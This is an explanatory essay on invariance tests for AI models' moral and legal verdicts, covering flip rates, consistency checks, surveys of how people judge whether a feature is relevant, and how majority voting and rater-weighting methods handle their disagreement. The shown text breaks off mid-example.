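# Keeping rater disagreement in the relevance labels of AI invariance tests

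## What an invariance test is and where its relevance labels come from

An invariance test checks whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model that makes moral or legal judgments changes its answer to a case when the tester changes one feature that ought to make no difference. Researchers run such tests mostly on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, because people now bring them personal dilemmas and legal questions that have no answer key. The test works without one, but someone must decide beforehand which features ought to make no difference. People disagree about that, yet a test set typically records only one answer to the question. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for human language, have developed ways to keep the differing answers, and keeping them changes what a model's score means.

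### Pairs, flips and flip rates

A case is a written description of a situation that calls for judgment, such as a criminal file, a family quarrel or a bail application. The verdict is the model's answer, which may be a category ("at fault", "bail denied") or a number, such as a prison term. Two versions of a case that differ in one feature make a pair. If the people who built the pair consider the feature irrelevant, the pair is an invariance test, and the model should give both versions the same verdict. If they consider it relevant, the pair is a sensitivity test, and the verdict should change. Testers need both kinds because a model that answers "guilty" to every case passes every invariance test and fails every sensitivity test.

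A flip is a change of the model's verdict between the two cases of a pair. The flip rate is then simple arithmetic:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{pairs that flip}}{\text{pairs tested}}$$

A tester might start with a theft case whose file describes the defendant as a man, then make a second version in which the defendant is a woman and the stolen goods and criminal record are the same. The tester asks the AI for a prison term in each version. If the two terms differ, such as twelve months and nine months, the pair counts as a flip. If 30 of 200 such pairs flip, the flip rate is 15 percent.

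In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale with Chinese criminal judgments. They produced 177,100 versions of case facts from 1,100 judicial documents and 65 features, such as the defendant's sex, the level of the court, and whether the court broadcast the trial online. For each feature, they computed the share of documents in which the model's output differed when the feature changed, then averaged these shares, weighted by sample size. They call the result inconsistency, but it is effectively a flip rate. Across 15 models, at the setting with the least randomness, it averaged more than 15 percent, though the paper also reports it as around 18 percent.

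If a flip rate counts every difference in prison terms, a change from 36 to 37 months counts the same as a change from 36 to 60. A flip rate also doesn't show the direction of the changes, so Hu and colleagues measure bias separately, as a systematic shift for or against one group. Some flips are random, because a model can change its verdict when it gets the identical case again. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) compare their flip rates with this background randomness.

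### Testing without an answer key

The idea behind invariance tests comes from metamorphic testing in software engineering. When nobody can write down a program's correct output in advance, engineers run the program on related inputs and check whether the outputs are related as they should be. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to language models with CheckList, a testing method and software tool. One of its test types is the invariance test, in which the tester changes an input in a way that preserves the correct label and checks that the prediction stays the same. One such test swapped place names in tweets to airlines, which should not change a tweet's sentiment. Google's commercial sentiment model failed 20.8 percent of the time.

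CheckList also has a directional expectation test, in which the tester knows which way the prediction should or should not move. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its predicted sentiment more positive. When the label itself should change, this is a sensitivity test. Given two questions about the population of England, for instance, the tester replaces England with Turkey in only one, and the model should no longer class them as duplicates. Ribeiro and colleagues stress that both invariance and directional tests can run on unlabelled data, because the tester compares two predictions with each other, not with a correct answer. The failure rates they report are out of date, since they come from systems of 2019 and 2020, but the test design is still used.

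Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave the idea a general form. Suppose that whenever some inputs stand in a relation $P$, the true answers to them, whatever those may be, stand in a relation $Q$. Then a model $f$ is consistent if its own outputs stand in $Q$ every time the inputs stand in $P$. For two inputs $a$ and $b$ this reads:

$$\text{if } P(a, b), \text{ then } Q\big(f(a), f(b)\big)$$

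Invariance is the simplest instance. $P$ is the condition that two inputs are the same in everything that counts, and $Q$ is the condition that the outputs are the same. The clearest example from Fluri and colleagues is the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero. It plays better than any human, so no human can tell whether its evaluation of a given board is right. But on a board without pawns or castling rights, rotating the position changes nothing about the game. Fluri and colleagues found positions where a rotation or a mirroring changed the engine's estimate of the winning chances by up to 69 percent. At least one of the two estimates must be wrong, and the tester can know this without knowing which.

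Invariance tests are appealing in law and morals because verdicts there are hard to check. A court that jails a suspect never learns whether he would have offended again, and people disagree about what the right decision was. Fluri and colleagues ran two legal experiments. The first used 500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and a classifier that predicts whether a state violated the Convention. When they paraphrased the one fact to which the classifier gave most weight, half of the "no violation" predictions flipped, compared with 7 percent in the other direction. In the second, GPT-3.5-turbo made bail decisions for 1,560 suspects whose criminal records the researchers had made better or worse. In 78 cases (5 percent), the model refused bail on the original record but no longer refused it on a worse one. A criminal record is plainly relevant to bail, so the second experiment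 tests the direction of a change and is not an invariance test.

The inference "at least one verdict is wrong" is only as strong as the step from $P$ to $Q$. In chess, the rules of the game justify that step. For bail, hardly anyone would argue that an extra felony is a reason for leniency. The step is weaker for paraphrases, which the researchers checked by hand, conceding that some may describe different events. They also assume that a true answer exists even where nobody knows it, which is a safer assumption for a chess position than for a family quarrel. If the changed feature does bear on the case, both verdicts may be right, and a good judge would have changed the verdict too.

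An invariance test therefore requires someone to judge that a feature does not matter, instead of deciding what the right verdict is. This judgment is often easier, which is why the method is useful, but it isn't always easy.

### Who says that a feature is irrelevant

A relevance judgment is one person's answer to whether a feature should affect the verdict. A relevance label is what the test set records about the feature, whether one answer or a distribution of answers. In the tests described so far, the label is a single word and usually comes from the people who built the test.

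Law can supply some of the relevance labels. In Chapter 1 of its guidelines, the U.S. Sentencing Commission states that its recommended sentencing ranges are neutral as to the defendant's race, sex, national origin, creed and socioeconomic status, and that they "generally" do not reflect education, employment record or family ties. The guidelines therefore give firmer support to a test pair that swaps the defendant's sex than to one that swaps a steady job for unemployment. The Commission also notes in that chapter that courts must consider a variety of factors when they impose a sentence.

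Hu and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. Their team of legal experts chose the 65 features and, for some of them, excluded certain crimes because Chinese law can make the feature relevant to those crimes. A defendant's occupation should not affect the sentence for most crimes, but it may be legally relevant in a bribery case. Whether a feature is irrelevant therefore depends on the case, so a list of irrelevant features that doesn't specify cases will be wrong for some of them.

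When no statute settles what is irrelevant, test builders use their own judgment. For *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short pleasant, neutral or unpleasant anecdotes before moral scenarios. They removed by hand anecdotes about extreme events, such as a death in the family, because such an event might excuse a person from ordinary duties. They also removed anecdotes with a moral lesson. They still call moral irrelevance "highly subjective and contextual" and decline to guarantee it for all purposes.

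### MORPH-1K and its two experts

MORPH-1K, a benchmark from July 2026, applies the method with very little human labelling. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) use it to test whether models still pick out the morally relevant features of a case when irrelevant details are added. They had GPT-5.4 write 4,532 short dilemmas, rejected 318 that failed a dictionary-based check of their moral vocabulary, and selected 1,000 spread almost evenly across four social settings and fifty combinations of moral concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty.

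They then added three kinds of noise. They put one of the anecdotes from Shaw and colleagues before some vignettes, had GPT-5.4 write extra details into others, and in the third condition put the question after a stranger's unrelated chatbot conversation. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, listed every morally relevant feature they could identify, three times for each version.

Because the answers are lists, Kilov and colleagues measured how similar the lists were instead of checking whether a verdict flipped. An embedding model turns a text into a long row of numbers (4,096 of them here), and texts with related meanings get rows that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two rows gives a similarity score with a maximum of 1. For each feature in one list, they took the best match in the other, then averaged the results. To learn what a low score looks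 like, they computed each model's average similarity across 500 random pairs of vignettes on unrelated subjects. This floor ranged from 0.57 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.69 for Qwen 3.6 Plus.

Every model scored above its floor under every kind of noise, with the smallest margin about 0.16. Average similarity between noisy and clean answers was between 0.80 and 0.86. A far smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored at or below the floor in several conditions, which is decent evidence that the measure can detect a failure. However, the number of features on the lists changed significantly for most models and most kinds of noise. Kilov and colleagues interpret this as a change of format, but acknowledge that it could also reflect moral shifts too fine for their measure to detect.

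That second reading deserves some weight because the floor, the similarity between answers to entirely different dilemmas, is easy to clear. A list that kept its five sensible features and gained a silly sixth from the noise would pass. Shaw and colleagues used the same anecdotes but looked at which action a model chose. In one small model, unpleasant anecdotes lowered the probability of the rule-abiding choice by more than 30 percent on average, even in clear-cut scenarios. Their models were mostly much smaller, so both results can be true, but a stable list of features does not guarantee a stable verdict.

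Kilov and colleagues also concede that invariance is necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity, since a model that gave generic, template-like answers would score as perfectly invariant. The floor offers some protection, because a model with one answer for everything would have a floor of 1 and could never score above it. A model with one stock answer for each type of dilemma would still pass.

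Two experts checked whether the added details were irrelevant to the dilemma. They used sequential sampling, which means checking cases one after another and stopping once the result looks settled. They stopped at 30 vignettes, with almost total agreement that the details were irrelevant. Kilov and colleagues report this check only for the added details. The claim that the other noise was irrelevant rests on the earlier filtering by hand for the anecdotes and on random selection for the chat histories.

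Thirty vignettes out of 1,000 is a small sample. Even if the two experts had agreed on all 30, and the 30 had been drawn at random, the result would still be compatible at the usual 95 percent level with disputes over nearly one vignette in ten. The deeper problem, which a larger sample would not fix, is that agreement between two experts is weak evidence of how a hundred other people would answer. The builders also made their task harder when they strengthened the noise by asking GPT-5.4 for details that might be morally relevant in other circumstances, because readers are most likely to object to those details.

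### One pair and a hundred raters

One of their sample vignettes shows how a detail added as noise may be relevant. Every New Year, the Patel family reads aloud a letter from its eldest member and divides up the care of ageing relatives. Anika wants to skip the ritual and pay an agency, partly because the ritual presses the same women into unpaid work. Her father objects. The noisy version adds the sound of a ticking clock, clinking cups, and the fact that Anika works as a nurse, which could bear on the dispute over care.

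Nobody will argue that the clock matters to the verdict, but readers may disagree about the nursing. One may think that Anika's training gives her a stronger duty to care for her relatives herself, another that a woman who nurses strangers all week has a better claim to be excused, and a third that her job is irrelevant. Suppose a tester drops the clock and the cups, makes the nursing the only difference between the two versions, and asks whether Anika would be wrong to skip the ritual. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that 100 raters say how the nursing should affect the verdict. Seventy say it should make no difference, 12 say it should change the verdict, and 18 say it should count for something but not enough to change the verdict.

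The irrelevance share, $s$, is the share of raters who say the feature should make no difference in this pair, here 0.70. The change share, $c$, is the share who say the verdict should change, here 0.12. The two need not add up to 1, because a rater can think the feature carries weight without being decisive, as the other eighteen do here. A model that keeps its verdict does what 88 of the raters want, though only 70 of them think the nursing is irrelevant.

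MORPH-1K labels the nursing irrelevant and does not record the other thirty answers. A flip therefore counts as an error, even though twelve raters would call it the correct response. When raters disagree like this about relevance, what should the test set record, and what does a flip show about the model?

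## What people are asked about relevance, and how far they disagree

The hundred invented raters who considered Anika's nursing job all answered one precise question, which was how that detail should affect that verdict. Surveys of real people seldom ask this. They ask something close to it, and readers then take the answers as findings about relevance in general. At least five different questions get mixed up in this way:

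1. Should whoever decides consider the feature at all?
2. In which direction should it count?
3. May a computer system use it as an input?
4. May two people who differ only in this feature receive different outcomes?
5. Would the feature change your own verdict in this case?

One rater can answer these questions differently without contradicting herself. Suppose Ruth reads a bail application from a 45-year-old with a clean record who is charged with shoplifting. In a second version the applicant is 20 and everything else is the same. Ruth thinks a judge should consider age, and she would count youth against the applicant because young people offend more often. She would not let a risk-scoring program use age, because people don't choose their age. If a colleague made only the 20-year-old report to the police each week, she would accept that as fair. Yet her own verdict would be the same in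 both versions. She would release the applicant, because she thinks nobody should await a shoplifting trial in jail.

If a tester asked Ruth only whether age deserves consideration, the pair would become a sensitivity test, and a model that released both applicants, as Ruth would, would fail it. If the tester asked for her verdicts, the pair would become an invariance test. Ruth adds to neither the irrelevance share nor the change share from the previous section.

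### Ventilators: what should count, and which way

The best evidence on the first two questions comes from two surveys of UK residents in the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when British hospitals feared running out of ventilators. Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022) report them in *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* In the first survey, 525 people read that a doctor might have to choose which patients get the available ventilators. They then typed five patient features that it would be morally wrong for the doctor to ignore and five that it would be morally wrong to consider, and a coder sorted the answers into categories.

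When asked which features to consider, 81 percent of participants named age, 73 percent general health and 72 percent the prospect of recovery. When asked which to leave out, 56 percent named race, 45 percent gender, 41 percent economic status and 19 percent age. These figures only count what came to people's minds, so the 81 and 19 percent are not two sides of a vote on age. Similarly, the 44 percent who didn't name race as a feature to leave out were not calling it relevant, and only 4 percent of participants named it as one to consider. The instructions also used age as an example, which made people more likely to name it. Unprompted answers can greatly understate support for a feature. Only 3 percent named pregnancy in the first survey, yet 86 percent of participants in the second, who saw it on a list, said it should count in the patient's favour.

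Of the explanations people gave for naming age, 64 percent were about medical considerations such as life expectancy or the chance of recovery. In those explanations, age was a proxy for the medical considerations. If a tester states the patient's prognosis in a case and then changes only the age, many of the people who named age may no longer think it matters.

For the second survey, 505 other people rated 30 features on a scale from +3 (should count strongly in favour of the patient) to −3 (strongly against), with 0 for a feature that should not count either way. Each rating therefore covers both whether a feature should count and in which direction. Chan and colleagues tested the two separately, checking first whether the share of nonzero ratings differed reliably from one half, and then whether the average rating differed reliably from zero. The table gives five of the features. The 2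 percent for dependents and the 24 percent for frailty are what remains after subtracting the shares the paper reports from 100 percent.

| The patient… | In favour | Neither | Against | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has several dependents | 57% | 41% | 2% | 1.06 |
| is disabled | 37% | 43% | 20% | 0.44 |
| is frail | 43% | 24% | 33% | 0.41 |
| is obese | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.12 |
| has a low chance of survival | 28% | 21% | 51% | −0.21 |

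Nearly four in five raters thought a low chance of survival should count, but they disagreed about whether it should raise or lower a patient's priority for a ventilator. Chan and colleagues suggest that some raters wanted the ventilator to go where it would do the most good, while others thought patients with a poor prognosis were worse off and so should get priority. They did not ask for reasons, so this is a guess, though a sensible one. The average of −0.21 was too close to zero to pass their threshold, which was strict because they were testing 30 features. Low expected quality of life split raters in the same way, with 59 percent giving it weight but an average of 0.03.

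An average near zero can therefore mean that raters don't care about a feature or that they care in opposite directions. A past non-violent crime averaged −0.03, almost the same as low quality of life, but at least 60 percent of raters said the crime should not count at all. Frailty and belonging to a minority race also had similar averages, 0.41 and 0.40, yet about three quarters of raters gave frailty some weight and more than three quarters gave race none. Frailty passes both statistical tests, although a third of raters would count it against the patient.

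The answer format also affects the label. "Neither" was the most common of the three answers about disability, so a test builder who used the most common answer would record disability as irrelevant. But 57 percent of raters gave it weight in one direction or the other, so most would probably have said yes if asked only whether it matters.

Disagreement about direction also limits which raters can want a particular flip. Suppose the patient gets the ventilator in the first version of a pair, and the second version makes the patient frail. Raters who count frailty in the patient's favour want the same verdict. Only the 33 percent who count it against the patient could want a change, and some of them will think it too minor to decide the matter. If the patient is refused the ventilator in the first version, only the 43 percent who count frailty in the patient's favour could want a change. The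 change share therefore depends on the starting verdict, and a survey about features in general can give at most an upper limit on it. Chan and colleagues note that people who call a feature relevant may still think it should not be decisive unless the two patients differ a great deal. They cite an earlier study of organ allocation in which people often declined to choose when the difference was small.

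### What people would let a program use

The question about inputs has its own literature, most of it on bail. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 Americans about COMPAS, a commercial tool that some U.S. courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of offending. For each of ten kinds of information that COMPAS collects, respondents rated on a seven-point scale whether it was fair to use that information in bail decisions. Among the 196 respondents from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for online tasks, 95 percent thought it fair to use the current charges and 94 percent the defendant's own criminal history. They split almost evenly over personality, which 46 percent thought fair to use and 44 percent unfair, while 10 percent were neutral.

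To put a number on such splits, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues used Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly answers spread over the options. If $p_i$ is the share of people who chose option $i$ and there are $k$ options, then

$$\text{consensus} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln k}$$

The result is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when every option gets an equal share. With the ratings grouped into unfair, neutral and fair, personality scores 0.14 and current charges 0.78. Schooling scores only 0.29, even though 71 percent thought it unfair to use. Unlike an average, this measure separates a split from indifference, but it ignores the order of the options, so a crowd divided between "fair" and "unfair" scores the same as one divided between "fair" and "neutral".

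The same respondents also rated each feature on eight properties, including whether it is "relevant for making this decision", whether it is private, whether a person can choose it, and whether it causes people to breach bail. Relevance had by far the strongest link to fairness. Each extra point on the relevance scale multiplied the odds that a respondent would approve of using the feature by 2.47, compared with 1.29 for the next strongest property, causing people to breach bail. Among features they found equally relevant, respondents were less likely to approve of those they considered private or likely to trap people in a vicious cycle.

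A simple statistical classifier used each respondent's eight property ratings to predict whether that person would call a feature fair to use, and it was right about 88 percent of the time. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people reason about fairness in much the same way and disagree mainly about what the features are like, especially about what causes what. It seems too hopeful to infer that better evidence on causes could settle many disputes about relevance, because the prediction depends heavily on the relevance rating, and someone who calls a feature relevant to a bail decision is already close to approving its use. The classifier also did worst on the doubtful cases, getting 36 percent of the "slightly unfair" ratings and 33 percent of the neutral ones wrong, against 1 percent of the most favourable ratings.

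How researchers ask which inputs a model should use can greatly affect the answers. In van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2019), *Crowdsourcing Perceptions of Fair Predictors for Machine Learning*, 90 crowdworkers voted on whether to keep each predictor in a prediction model after seeing a graph of how reoffending varied with it. For age, 86.7 percent voted to keep it. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation of U.S. Recidivism*, asked 234 Americans which features a risk model should use, and 35.5 percent chose age, 17.5 percent sex and 6.0 percent race. The two surveys also differ in their recruits, year and wording, so the graphs can't explain the whole gap, but they clearly swayed some people. One worker in the earlier study wrote about race: "I really hate to include this one, but the chart doesn't lie." Van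 Berkel and colleagues had made up two of the graphs to check whether workers were paying attention, and 13.3 percent still voted to keep left-handedness after seeing a made-up graph that linked it to reoffending.

The answers also vary with who gives them. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2022) asked 329 Americans in December 2021 to rate how fair it is to use eight features of defendants, and compared the ratings with the respondents' politics, demographics and experience. The average fairness rating rose by 0.24 points with each of the four steps from "very liberal" to "very conservative", or about one point in total on the seven-point scale. This difference was largest for juvenile offences. The roughly 48 respondents who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.8 points lower than the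 others did. Age, gender, race and education showed no consistent link to the ratings. These are correlations, and the sample was too small to rule out moderate effects of some rarer experiences, such as working in law.

Liberals and conservatives nevertheless ranked the eight features in nearly the same order. A test builder who takes whoever signs up will therefore probably get the order about right, but the irrelevance share for any one feature will partly reflect the recruits' politics. About half of this sample was liberal, even though the researchers had deliberately recruited more conservatives, who are usually scarce on such platforms.

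### Different outcomes for similar defendants

The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues mainly studied whether two people may receive different outcomes, the question closest to what an invariance test checks. They were interested in individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar outcomes. Applying it requires a rule for who counts as similar, which amounts to labeling attributes as relevant or irrelevant. For example, if the rule ignores age, giving different risk scores to a 20-year-old and a 45-year-old with the same criminal record counts as unfair, but if it considers age, the two may not count as similar and the difference may be acceptable.

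Each participant judged 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland with similar criminal histories. A prediction model had rated one defendant in each pair low-risk and the other high-risk, and the participant said whether this was fair. A control group saw only four facts about each defendant's charges and criminal record. Three other groups saw the same pairs with one more fact about each defendant: race, sex or age group. In the control group, 54.0 percent of the ratings were "fair", compared with 55.9 percent in the group shown race, 58.5 percent in the group shown age and 54.2 percent in the group shown sex. None of the differences was statistically significant.

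That is weaker evidence of no effect than it looks. The difference for age is 4.5 points, with a rough 95 percent interval from about zero to nine points. That interval is too narrow because it treats all 3,276 ratings as independent, although each person gave 14. In four of the 14 pairs, the two defendants had the same race, sex and age group, so the extra fact could not explain their different scores. No one judged the same pair both with and without the extra fact, a limit of the design that also matters for flip rates.

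Opposite reactions may also have cancelled each other out, as they did in the ventilator survey. Participants could explain their ratings in writing, and 66 explanations mentioned age. In 62 percent of these, the writer used age to defend the different scores, usually arguing that a younger person is less mature or has more years left in which to offend. In another 17 percent, the writer used age to call the scores unfair, for example because an older defendant's conviction might be decades old. Only 13 explanations mentioned race, and in 11 of them the writer called the scores unfair and gave race no role in the judgment.

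Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a test of individual fairness should consider age and sex and ignore race, but their experiment does not show this. Neither sex nor race had a detectable effect on the ratings, which if anything moved slightly more for race. They argue for including sex partly because showing it did not significantly worsen people's fairness judgments, but that is equally true of race.

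Their decision rule is also doubtful. They planned to drop a feature from the similarity rule if showing it made participants more willing to call the different scores fair. But someone who accepts different scores because one defendant is 20 and the other 45 is treating age as relevant. A similarity rule that ignored age would flag the pair even though this person considers the scores fair, which is a reason to include age in the rule.

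The conclusion rests mainly on legal and policy arguments. U.S. courts scrutinise official distinctions by race most strictly, distinctions by sex less strictly and distinctions by age least. Nguyen and colleagues add that rates of violence differ by age and sex. They concede that some studies report such differences by race as well, but argue that historical discrimination may explain them. They also imagine two defendants who are identical except for race and receive opposite scores. They assume that almost everyone would call this unfair, whereas people could reasonably disagree if the defendants differed only in sex or age.

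They may be right, but the imagined pair is an invariance test, and they assumed the answer when they could have asked their 234 participants. The real pairs were less well controlled. In the example they print, the high-risk defendant had two previous convictions and the low-risk defendant had one, so a participant could accept the different scores without thinking about race. Their direct question doesn't settle the matter either, because a person may reject sex as an input to a program and still accept different scores for a man and a woman with the same record.

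### From a feature to a verdict

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people decide if something breaks a rule by simple deduction from the features the rule names. The researchers wrote four fictional rules: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a code for dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for online comments. Each rule depended on three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal. One group of crowdworkers saw an image or a short text and marked which features were present, without seeing the rule. If a worker marked at least one feature, the researchers counted that worker's response as a violation. A second group saw the rule and said directly whether the item broke it. Each rule had 2,000 items, and 20 people in each group judged each item.

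The people who judged the rule found fewer violations than the people who listed features. On average the gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For meals, the two groups' answers differed significantly on 37.8 percent of the items, and on 63 percent of the contentious items, where at least a fifth of the feature-based labels disagreed with the rest. Balagopalan and colleagues told a third group what kind of setting the features were for, such as clothes for an office, and still found a gap. In a check on part of the data, the order in which people gave their verdict and listed the features made no significant difference.

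The rule had already settled which features counted, so these results do not come from disagreement about relevance. People still hesitated to go from "this meal is high in sugar" to "this meal breaks the policy". Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict could harm someone, though they did not test this. Image and text classifiers trained on the feature-based labels found more violations than human judges did, and lost as much accuracy as if 20 to 40 percent of their training labels had been random noise.

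For a test of moral or legal verdicts, this means that a builder cannot work out the change share just from knowing that raters consider a feature relevant and that the case contains it. The estimate would probably be too high. How much too high is uncertain, because many of the disputes in these experiments were about borderline facts, such as whether a dog is large, and a defendant's age is less open to dispute. Ruth's shoplifting case suggests that some error would remain even when the facts are clear, since she knows exactly how old both applicants are and releases them anyway. To learn how many people would do the same, a tester has to show raters both versions of the case and ask separately whether the feature should make any difference here and whether the verdict should change.

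## What majority voting keeps and what it discards

After putting both questions to a hundred raters, a tester must decide what to store. Testers usually store a gold label, a single answer that counts as correct for scoring, and it is most often the majority's answer. The argument for this is good when its assumptions hold, but they hold for only some relevance judgments. Where they fail, majority voting discards answers that were not mistakes.

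### How voting removes mistakes

The argument goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. Suppose that a question has a right answer, that each rater finds it with the same probability $p$ above one half, and that the raters err independently of one another. If an odd number $n$ of raters vote, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

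If five raters are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority is right 84 percent of the time (the chances of exactly three, four and five being right are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168). With eleven such raters the majority is right 92 percent of the time, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent as more join. This improves a test set because some paid raters misread a case or click the wrong button, and a tester who kept one answer per pair would store those mistakes as labels.

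*Jury Theorems* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that every jury theorem needs facts that make a vote correct or incorrect. Dietrich and Spiekermann's book chapter of the same title calls the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption of such theorems. Some relevance judgments meet this assumption. For example, Chapter 1 of the U.S. sentencing guidelines settles whether they are neutral as to sex, so a rater who gets this wrong has made a mistake. But no text settles whether Anika's nursing job matters to her family's quarrel. A reader who believes in moral facts can hold that there is still a right answer, and another can deny it, but neither can show the tester which of the hundred raters have found it.

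Raters may also interpret the question differently when a survey asks only whether a feature is "relevant". The encyclopedia entry describes ambiguous questions as a bigger problem than missing facts in much political voting.

If raters are right less than half the time, a majority vote is less accurate than a single rater. When five independent raters are each right 40 percent of the time, their majority is right only 32 percent of the time. Nobody can measure raters' accuracy on contested moral questions without an answer key, but the vote split provides some evidence. If a hundred raters were each right 70 percent of the time and erred independently, about 70 of them would agree, and a 51–49 split would almost never occur. A tester who sees such a split should conclude that the raters do little better than chance on this question, or that they are not making independent errors about a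 single truth. In either case, Condorcet's theorem gives little reason to trust the majority.

Secret voting does not make errors independent either, because raters share evidence, concepts and instructions. A misleading graph can lead many of them to the same wrong answer, as apparently happened in the survey by van Berkel and colleagues. Suppose the description is clear in three quarters of the cases, where each rater is right 85 percent of the time, and misleading in the rest, where each is right only 25 percent of the time. Each rater is then right 70 percent of the time overall. But a majority of five is right 76 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent if errors were independent. Adding raters doesn't help, because the majority of a large group gets almost every clear case right and almost every misleading one wrong, so its accuracy settles at 75 percent.

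The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between independence and competence. The raters are competent over all cases, but their errors are then correlated. Their errors are independent within the misleading cases alone, where the raters do worse than chance.

### Weighting raters by their reliability

A plain vote counts a careless rater's label as much as a careful one's. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to weight raters without an answer key. They developed the method for patient records, where errors occur and different doctors may record the same patient's history differently. They assumed that each item has one true category and that each rater has a fixed probability of giving each answer for each true category.

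The calculation starts with provisional labels, such as the majority's. The analyst uses them to estimate how often each rater says "relevant" when the label is "relevant" and when it is "irrelevant". The analyst then uses these estimates to recompute how probable each label is, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through a small example that carries over to relevance if their first category stands for "relevant" and their second for "irrelevant". Suppose that 20 percent of the features in a test set are truly relevant. Raters A and B call a feature relevant and rater C calls it irrelevant. When a feature is truly relevant, A says so 75 percent of the time, B 65 percent and C 90 percent. When it is truly irrelevant, A still says "relevant" 40 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 20 percent.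 The two possible truths then get these weights:

$$\text{relevant: } 0.2 \times 0.75 \times 0.65 \times 0.10 = 0.00975$$

$$\text{irrelevant: } 0.8 \times 0.40 \times 0.30 \times 0.80 = 0.0768$$

Dividing the first weight by the sum of the two gives a probability of only 0.11 that the feature is relevant, although two of the three raters said it was. The probability is low partly because relevant features are rare here. Even if they were as common as irrelevant ones, it would be 0.34, because C is the most reliable of the three raters.

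The method works well where its assumptions are plausible. Passonneau and Carpenter applied it to crowdsourced labels for the sense of a word in a sentence, with up to 25 labels per sentence. They got labels with a high estimated certainty for most sentences, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, at less than half the cost of the usual procedure. The annotators chose from a fixed list of dictionary senses, so most sentences probably had a right answer.

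With moral relevance, the calculation can treat a settled difference of opinion as unreliability. Suppose most of a panel thinks parenthood should make no difference to bail, and one rater, Miriam, thinks it always should. The provisional labels follow the majority, so Miriam appears to err on every pair about parenthood, and her answers lose weight on the other pairs too. If another rater answers "irrelevant" every time because she believes nothing about a defendant's private life should count, her answers lose even more weight. Passonneau and Carpenter show that an answer that doesn't vary with the true category cancels out of the calculation. They have in mind people who click without reading, but the result is the same for this rater.

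### What a single label leaves out

With 100 raters, the label "irrelevant" can stand for a 99–1 split or a 51–49 split. In the closer vote, the label would reverse if two raters changed their minds. A flip on such a pair contradicts only 51 raters, yet it counts as much as a flip that 99 raters would call an error. If a model flipped on 15 percent of a hundred pairs of each kind, the two scores would mean very different things, but a tester couldn't tell that from the labels. When panels are small, a different set of raters might also have produced the opposite label.

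A soft label, which records the share of raters who gave each answer, keeps the margin that majority voting discards, but not which raters gave which answer. Suppose that on each of 50 pairs, 80 raters say the feature is irrelevant and 20 disagree. The 20 may be different people each time or the same people throughout, say members of a religious community who give weight to vows that others ignore. The soft label is 80–20 on every pair in both cases. Only disaggregated labels, which record each rater's answer, can show that the same group was outvoted on all 50 pairs.

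*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) compares each annotator's answers with the majority's answers on the same texts. It covers eight yes-or-no tasks from three collections of texts labelled for hate speech, sentiment or emotion. The comparison uses Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two sets of answers are identical and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. For joy, the majority matched most annotators about equally well. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3, and for sentiment more than 450 of 1,481 had very low agreement with the majority.

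Some of this is probably noise, since the sentiment annotators labelled only about 40 texts each on average. Kappa also runs low when one answer is rare, as Passonneau and Carpenter point out, and few texts may have expressed disgust. But each annotator's own vote helped form the majority, which raises the agreement.

The evidence about groups is weaker and comes only from the sentiment texts, the one collection with information on annotators' backgrounds. White annotators agreed with the majority more than Black annotators did (average kappa 0.42 against 0.37). The gap is statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group. The reported test also implies about 2,390 annotators, more than the 1,481 in the dataset, so its precision is doubtful. Differences by gender and politics were not significant. Majority labels clearly misrepresent many individuals, but better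 data is needed to show that they misrepresent particular groups.

Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend that builders release each annotator's answers, preferably without names, and background information when they can do so responsibly. Supporters of data perspectivism, the view that data should keep raters' differing judgments instead of merging them into one truth, want builders to do the same.

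### Majorities that contradict one another

Voting can also produce a set of labels that no rater holds and no model can satisfy. For example, three men apply for bail on the same burglary charge and have the same criminal record. Applicant x is 20 and has no children. Applicant y is 45 and has no children. Applicant z is 45 and is raising a small daughter.

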